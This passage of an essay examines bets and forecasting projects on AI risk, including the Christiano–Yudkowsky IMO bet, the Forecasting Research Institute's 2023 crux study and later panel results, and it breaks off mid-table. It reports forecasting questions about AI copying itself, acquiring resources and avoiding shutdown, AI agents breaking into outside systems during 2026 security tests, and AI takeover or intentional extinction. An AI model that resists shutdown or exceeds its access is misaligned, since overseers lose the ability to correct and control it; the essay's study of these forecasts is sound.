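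No money was involved. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because his probability was twice Christiano's. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. A reader objected that doubling was far too much when neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as advice to observers and moved the passage to a footnote.

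He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won silver or bronze.

Readers found problems with both tests. One, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, said that computers can solve some types of problems by brute calculation. He thought a specialized program might have won gold this way in 2015 with little real problem-solving ability. Another noted that the "hardest" problem could be easy for a machine, since problem 3 of 2005 has a one-line proof if the right software tool exists. Christiano accepted that both tests were noisy.

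The deadline caused more trouble. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders there argued about whether a new model would count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them in training. Christiano answered that by then he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

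Shortly before that contest, with the market at 45%, he posted a long list of clarifications on Manifold. Only complete solutions would earn credit. Developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If they didn't reveal how long a system had run and it seemed to need enormous computing power, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies had had until December to try the 2025 problems, but that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

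In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each company's model solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's own graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work.

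The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores depend heavily on the test conditions. A team can do much better if it gets extra time, has the questions rewritten, or submits only the best of many attempts. Tao declined to comment on any company's self-reported results unless it had disclosed its methods beforehand. His warning could have started a dispute over who had won the bet, but Christiano had already dealt with these points in his list. According to a reader's comment under the original post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. The market needed an acknowledgement from only one of the two men, so Yudkowsky didn't have to confirm it too.

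Mowshowitz thinks the outcome was "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he gave a 4% chance, and none did. On Christiano's own terms, though, the outcome is fairly clear. Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, and Christiano had to change his mind, but by less than he had promised to for a full success.

The bet produced a winner but did less to settle the original dispute. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were easy or moderate and required no new abilities, while the sixth was much harder than any problem an AI had previously solved at the contest. Mowshowitz was far more impressed, mostly because general-purpose language models had solved the five without tools. The bet's wording didn't distinguish such models from a specialized program.

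Christiano had warned from the start that the result would reveal little about whether progress is smooth. By his own numbers, the question was also a weak crux about timing. He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, and one would raise his estimate for transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, so the lack of one should lower it to 23.7%. The question therefore has less than 1% of the maximum value of information. When the market jumped in 2025, one reader admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". People who make such a bet should write down why they disagree as well as what they predict.

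### Ten tasks and two judges

Christiano would have liked "a bigger portfolio of bets", since a single result can depend on luck. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is critical of current AI, agreed on a bet closer to that. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries. The bet has just over a year left.

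One strange result matters less in a list of ten, but Brundage and Marcus themselves judge whether AI has done each task. Suppose they agree that it has done seven and disagree only about the books. The bet would then depend on what "Pulitzer-calibre" means, and resolution criteria should prevent that sort of argument. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, another pair guarded against this by getting Mowshowitz to agree in advance to decide the result if they couldn't.

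A task can also be a good test of AI without being a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a very similar coding task, with a deadline of 2030. The worried group's median forecast was 65% and the sceptics' was 70%, so the two groups would have had little reason to bet against each other on it.

### Bets on the end of the world

The ultimate question in the 2023 project has careful criteria that help forecasters picture the same event, but nobody can use them to find out who was right. A catastrophe counts as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a chosen panel believes it wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. If humanity went extinct, no panel would be left to judge. The other qualifying outcome, an unrecoverable collapse, has to last for a million years.

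Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into a milder form of the problem. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that the world economy would double within any four-year period before the world ended, and Christiano was happy to bet that it would. But Yudkowsky could win only when the world was too close to ending for such growth to happen first. Christiano called it "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out at that point.

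The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this problem in 2017 by paying the worried side first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky could use even if AI later ended the world. If AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

For Yudkowsky, this is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he has to repay only if the world survives. If he discounts future money at 2% a year, the deal is worthwhile for him if he thinks the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is above 35%. We shouldn't infer his actual estimate from the bet, because the sum is small and he joked that he was using Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

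Such a bet works less well when the deadline is distant or the probability is low. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and borrows money now, to be repaid in 2100 if no catastrophe has happened. That person should be willing to repay a third more than on an ordinary loan, but this adds only 0.4% a year over 74 years. A lender would probably worry more about whether the borrower's heirs will repay the loan.

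Another problem is that the borrower benefits from being right only if they spend the money before the catastrophe. Someone who sincerely expects the catastrophe will therefore save little for the repayment, so the lender's risk is greatest when the borrower is most sincere.

### Settling a question by vote

Some events, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), may be observable in principle but have no agreed measurement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI counts as existing once more than half of LEAP's panellists vote that it does. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.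 The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, if so, expected this to happen around 2050.

A vote guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict the opinions of future panellists as well as the technology. Nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2050, or whether its members will have raised their standards as AI improves. Panellists may also vote on questions they have forecast themselves, which gives them a reason to favour the answer they predicted. They could also disagree about the definition of AGI, because a footnote to the institute's summary describes it differently from the main text, as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A panellist who relies on the footnote could vote no on a system that meets the main text's definition.

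The choice of panel matters even more when there are two camps. One question in the 2023 project was whether there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. Experts chosen by the worried side were to decide. A sceptic who doesn't trust those experts has little reason to change their mind after their verdict. For a question about AI regulation, the organizers planned instead to settle unclear cases with a panel of experienced forecasters, half recommended by each camp. That seems much fairer, although an evenly split panel may not agree.

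Questions about votes are easy to misread. In a question covered by LEAP's first report, in 2025, the institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress) as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

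A predicted share of the vote is not a probability, because people with very different views of the future can give the same answer. Someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate" gives "rapid" no chance of winning. Someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that every panellist will choose "rapid", and otherwise none will, also expects an average share of 23%. A panellist can also choose the closest of three descriptions without everything in it having come true. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out these problems, and the institute corrected its wording. The later question about AGI avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

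### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring lets organizers score forecasters without waiting for the event or for a vote about it. They form two groups of people with good forecasting records and keep the groups apart. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions score best. If the other group's median for a risk is 3%, someone who said 2% scores better than someone who said 10%.

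The idea is that forecasters who can't communicate will expect one another to aim for the truth, since that is the most obvious target for both groups. Each forecaster can then best predict the other group's answer by giving their own honest estimate. But this works only if they trust the other group's judgement. If both groups share a mistaken belief, everyone gains points by repeating it, and a forecaster who has noticed the mistake loses points by saying so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned that forecasters can also copy the medians from an earlier tournament.

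Scoring people on how well they predict the other side's median estimate is a poor way to decide between camps that already know each other's numbers. A worried person can write "0.1%" for the sceptics' median and score perfectly without changing their own estimate of 25%. The exercise is more useful as a test of understanding. Before a debate, each side could predict how the other would answer less familiar conditional questions, such as how far a positive METR finding would raise their estimate. Large errors would show both sides where they have misunderstood each other.

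## Eight weeks of searching for cruxes about AI risk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to find the cruxes behind their disagreement about AI. This project produced the forecasts of 0.1% and 25%. The institute ran it because participants in an earlier, much larger project had argued for months and hardly changed their minds.

### The tournament that came first

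The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. In an account written with the institute, Bridget Williams reports that 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers in a similar account. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could win money for accurate forecasts, for writing arguments that persuaded others, and for predicting what others would forecast.

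The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the prizes.

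*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would be puzzling if the participants had patiently weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but is less puzzling if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to get away with when nobody will learn the answer for decades. As support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence, though, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable AI could sincerely make the same forecasts.

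Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were hard to remember. Most of this person's dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls, because they had enjoyed many conversations that changed people's minds, but perhaps none in a comment thread.

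In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organizers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to Judea Pearl's work, and the problem began to look solvable. He suspected that the person had other similar cruxes, but they never got around to discussing them.

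Alexander also doubted that people could absorb unfamiliar arguments about extinction in a couple of months while working on many other questions. The institute designed its next project partly to test criticisms like this.

### How the follow-up worked

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts among them.

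The institute paid participants for up to ten hours a week during April and May 2023. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The sceptics had extra preparation, which included reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions to question experts on AI risk. The organizers describe no equivalent preparation in sceptical arguments for the worried group, so the project was a better test of whether the sceptics would change their minds than of whether the worried group would.

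Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator who asked follow-up questions. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. They also started discussions on a private forum and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and also considered some from the expert interviews by McCaslin and colleagues. Every two weeks the organizers turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions written with more care.

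### Who changed their minds

Everyone estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, at the start and again at the end.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because members of the worried group lowered their estimates. Six did so, and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

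Three of the six who became less worried credited outside events. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover that fell short of existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the discussions, so the project may have caused even less convergence than the table suggests.

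### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough to understand each other. To check this, the researchers asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the other group's version of them.

The sceptics reproduced five of the worried group's six main arguments, including that alignment is technically hard and that competition will make developers careless. The worried group reproduced four of the sceptics' six. They knew the sceptics thought that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably keep AI under control. They left out the arguments that we have little reason to think AI would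 want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon, though a few worried participants mentioned versions of these, such as the time companies will need to build AI into the economy. The omissions matter because Rosenberg and colleagues later name AI's goals and the speed of events as major sources of the disagreement.

The researchers call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the summaries themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants said without being asked that it hadn't. A stricter test would have let each side grade the other's summaries.

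### What they could learn by 2030

For most questions about 2030, the two groups' estimates of AI risk barely came closer when both assumed the same answer. Different expectations about the next few years therefore probably don't explain much of their disagreement.

The best convergent crux was the METR question about AI copying itself and avoiding being switched off. One of its two versions was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs. For the median pair, Blake and Yael, the METR question should reduce disagreement by about 5%.

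A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from a negative finding, which would lower the worried group's median from 25% to about 23%. The worried participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers were good enough to catch the problem.

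The question looks better for some pairs. Riley, who was worried, put the risk at 30%, and Flint, a sceptic, put it at 1.1%. By the institute's measure, which uses a compromise probability of 10% for a positive finding, the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. Riley's own probability was 55%, and using it lowers the expected reduction to about 2%, because it makes a positive finding more likely and that finding would push the two further apart.

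Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group. At least half of each group would have kept the same estimate of the risk whatever the answer.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| Four peer-reviewed papers show AI models in different domains developing sub-goals useful for almost any aim | 65% | 14% |
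| At least 40% of a panel from fields such as neuroscience agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such sub-goals | 50% | 30% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| AI alone writes five academic review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| Supporters of one US party are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |

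The groups were 70 points apart on compulsory testing, but they could have argued or bet on it without changing anyone's view of extinction. The underlying topics may still be relevant. Several participants thought 4% growth would be unremarkable, since the US had reached it in the late 1990s. One thought the sub-goals would be so easy to demonstrate that the papers wouldn't mean much. Both groups considered the tendency to develop such sub-goals important, and responded more to questions that required stronger evidence of it.

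The worried group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The sceptics gave 2%, and even the most optimistic sceptic was below the least optimistic worried participant. This question had more value of information for the worried group than any question about 2030, but it was also one of the strongest divergent cruxes, meaning that learning the answer was expected to leave the two sides further apart. If the growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. One worried participant reasoned that such growth would mean people had found a way to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Economic growth settled almost all of the disagreement between the invented pair Alice and Bob because they agreed on what it would mean, whereas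 the real participants would have had to debate that first.

### Each side watches its own experts

For both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would by then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from that tournament, so this was partly about their own future opinions. The worried group's question was whether most of the five alignment researchers, who included Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates.

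The question about alignment researchers achieved 2.4% of the maximum value of information for the median worried participant and nothing for the median sceptic. If the researchers changed their minds, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. This made the question highly divergent, and it was expected to increase Riley and Claire's disagreement by about 10%. The worried group gave the other side's experts slightly more weight than the sceptics gave the alignment researchers. The superforecasters' question achieved 0.4% of the maximum for the worried group, compared with 1.2% for the sceptics.

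Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply planning to follow their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. A sceptic called Gus, so far unconvinced by the alignment researchers' reasoning, similarly said that whether to follow them would depend on why they had changed their minds.

These are poor questions for a debate because the answer depends on some unnamed event that would have persuaded the experts. A moderator could use them to find a better crux by asking a superforecaster what would raise their estimate to 5% and a worried researcher what would halve theirs.

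### When things go wrong, and how badly

The two groups gave similar estimates for very bad outcomes over the next thousand years in a survey that a participant suggested. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
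|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The medians for separate periods don't add up to the overall medians, but the worried group clearly placed most of the risk in this century, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries.

Both groups thought AI may well do great harm, and their totals were similar, but they expected different kinds of harm. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large drop in well-being by then, giving this a 4% chance against the worried group's 2%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors can't fully explain the gap over extinction, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI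 would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. The worried group put the chance of this at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

Although both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, the median sceptic thought AI would not replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group's median was 2045. Rosenberg and colleagues called three sceptics to ask why they expected this to take so long. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that AI's physical abilities would develop more slowly than its mental ones. They also thought powerful AI might cost too much to use widely, or that societies might decide not to use it. Two said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. That would make a good crux because researchers can check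 whether it happens.

The dates of 2045 and 2450 are less informative than they look. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as the main force if people chose to follow AI advisers who served their interests, or if humans gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some participants also didn't regard AI becoming the main force as bad in itself.

The groups also disagreed about what powerful AI would want. Sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and that few of them require killing everyone. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Worried participants replied that even an AI that didn't hate us might, in pursuing almost any large goal, take the resources we live on or remove us because we could interfere. Neither side could point to a test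 that would settle the question, and Blake complained that this made it hard to debate productively.

### Differences that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the groups have different general worldviews. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades, while the worried group thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter than they are. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, and the worried group distrusted comparisons with past technologies.

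The 2022 tournament gives some support to this explanation, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for the two risks. According to figures quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for extinction from AI was about eight.

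Part of the pattern could come from how people handle small numbers. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such figures, but nobody had tested this.

Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds on learning new ones. But by the researchers' own account, the participants learned few new facts about the future of AI in eight weeks of reading and discussion, so their failure to converge is weak evidence that they disagree about something deeper than facts.

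### How much the rankings can tell us

With only eleven people on each side, many questions could easily have ranked differently. The organizers also chose the participants because they disagreed with each other, so their medians don't represent the views of AI researchers or forecasters in general.

Nobody forecast what they would think if several cruxes came true together. Adding up the median reductions in disagreement for all the convergent questions about 2030, counting the METR question once, gives about a fifth of the gap. The true figure could be lower, since the questions overlap and other questions would widen the gap. It could also be higher, because several alarming events in a row might affect a sceptic far more than each would alone. Even a perfect set of questions about 2030 would cover only the first seven of the 77 years in dispute.

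Ten minutes may be too short for a conditional forecast. One question was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. If this happened, the worried group's median estimate of existential risk was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. They had started at 25%, so the same kind of disaster raised their estimate in the first version and lowered it in the second. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The calculated probabilities for what people would think if an event didn't happen are even less reliable.

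People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet during the same eight weeks, three of them lowered their estimates because politicians and the public had started paying attention. They may not have contradicted themselves, since a change in the political mood is different from a particular law. But this new attention was the most common reason worried participants gave for changing their minds, and they hadn't named it as one of their main cruxes.

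## What happened when the forecast questions came due

Debating cruxes is worth the effort only if people change their minds when the questions are answered. Most questions from the 2023 project on AI risk don't come due until 2030, but a few have nearly been answered, as have many from the 2022 tournament. Nobody seems to have asked the participants since then whether their estimates of extinction risk have changed. We can still check which side forecast better and how much, by their own account, the answers should have changed participants' estimates.

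### Scoring the tournament

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

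Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
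| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also predicted cheaper green hydrogen than the superforecasters did, but it cost more than either group had predicted. The experts had expected more from AI as well, but there their higher expectations made their forecasts more accurate.

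Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions also do little to separate people who understand AI from those who don't. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

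Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether we should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right. The tournament gives little support for doing so. The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An observer can't use these accuracy scores to decide whether the people who put the risk at 0.1% or those who put it at 25% have better judgement.

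Someone who thinks the risk depends mainly on how fast AI improves might reply that only the AI questions matter. On those four questions, the experts gave the true outcomes two and a half times as much probability on average. That is a reason to trust them more about how fast AI will improve, although the four results had much the same cause, so they aren't independent tests. The result doesn't show that the experts are right about what very capable AI will do.

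A later survey had a similar result. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress for AI Digest, a website about AI. Half of them expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI found that those who expected the machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

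Epoch AI suggests one reason good forecasts of test scores may not settle arguments about the longer term. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to useful work. Even a surprising test score can't be a crux for that pair. They would do better to forecast revenue, or some other sign that AI is doing people's jobs.

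### The 2023 questions in late 2026

Tournament participants did not have to say what a gold medal would imply about extinction. The 2023 project's questions are a better test because participants recorded what they would think if the answer to each one were yes. The table gives group medians for five of these questions (the "if no" figures are calculated).

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's chance | Their risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' chance | Their risk estimate if yes / if no |
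|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar project finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
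| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

The mathematics question is the closest to a final answer. It covers the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list and the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both lists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities used their software to check every step and certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

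The question resolves yes only if prompting an AI produced the key pieces of the solution and researchers at Open Philanthropy agree that it did. They don't seem to have published a ruling, but a no would be hard to justify.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In the 2023 project, the sceptics came closer than the worried group, giving twice the probability that the worried group did.

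Yet both groups had said that this result would hardly change their views. The question had 0.3% of the maximum value of information for the median worried participant and none for the median sceptic. The medians in the table even suggest that a yes would make the worried group slightly less worried. So a participant whose view doesn't change after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be responding as they said they would, since an event can surprise everyone without being a crux.

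A participant could also fairly object that their risk estimate assumed only that AI would solve such a problem sometime before 2030, and that a solution in 2026 suggests faster progress than one in late 2029. Nobody gave separate estimates for early and late solutions, so we can't tell from the project's forecasts whether this objection is an honest refinement or an afterthought.

The other four questions remain open. AI now writes programs far longer than 10,000 lines, so the coding question depends on the words "reliably" and "bug-free". A system that writes one impressive program but fails on the next isn't reliable, and a program that engineers had to repair wasn't bug-free. Rosenberg and colleagues took the detailed rules from the forecasting platform Metaculus, so those rules are the place to start when deciding who won.

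The 2023 forecasting question calls for a contest in 2030 on 100 questions, half of them with long historical records and half without. Recent results suggest that the AI would have a good chance. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out luck. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. The 2030 contest would be slightly harder for the AI, because a single system has to beat the combined forecast of a human team. In Wilson's ranking of individuals, four of the ten professionals finished above every AI.

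Other accounts are more favourable to AI forecasters. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July 2026 the institute found them statistically level with skilled humans on its own test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He lists conditional forecasts, the kind that a debate about cruxes needs, as a remaining challenge. If AI turns out to be good at them, two opponents could easily get a third opinion on hundreds of candidate cruxes, though they would still have to decide whether to trust it.

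The METR question was the project's best convergent crux. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems during several security tests, but the question resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that the best models have all three abilities, and none seems to have published that conclusion. The question could resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no before the end of 2030. Since most of the expected convergence depends on a no, the two groups will probably have to wait four more years.

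Nobody can answer the superforecasters' question early either, because it depends on a 2030 survey of the tournament's superforecasters. The project's report also words the question in two ways. One version applies the 5% threshold to extinction caused by AI, and the other applies it to "AI X-risk", which usually includes disasters that leave survivors. If the median forecast were 4% for extinction and 6% for existential risk, the answer would be no under the first wording and yes under the second.

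### A panel that answers the same question twice

The institute's LEAP panel provides more direct evidence of people changing their minds. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, its members forecast how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

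| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Most of the change came from the superforecasters, which makes sense if they were the ones who had underestimated AI, as in the tournament. The institute hadn't arranged a debate between the two groups, so events probably did more than argument to bring them together. In the 2023 project, eight weeks of organized discussion had hardly changed the sceptics' views.

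Still, the averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people can remember exactly how they divided their probabilities nine months earlier. The scale also measures how much AI will matter, for good or ill, so a person who moves from 7 to 9 may be no more worried than before.

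In its next survey of the panel, in May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within any five-year period. Participants gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
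|---|---|---|---|
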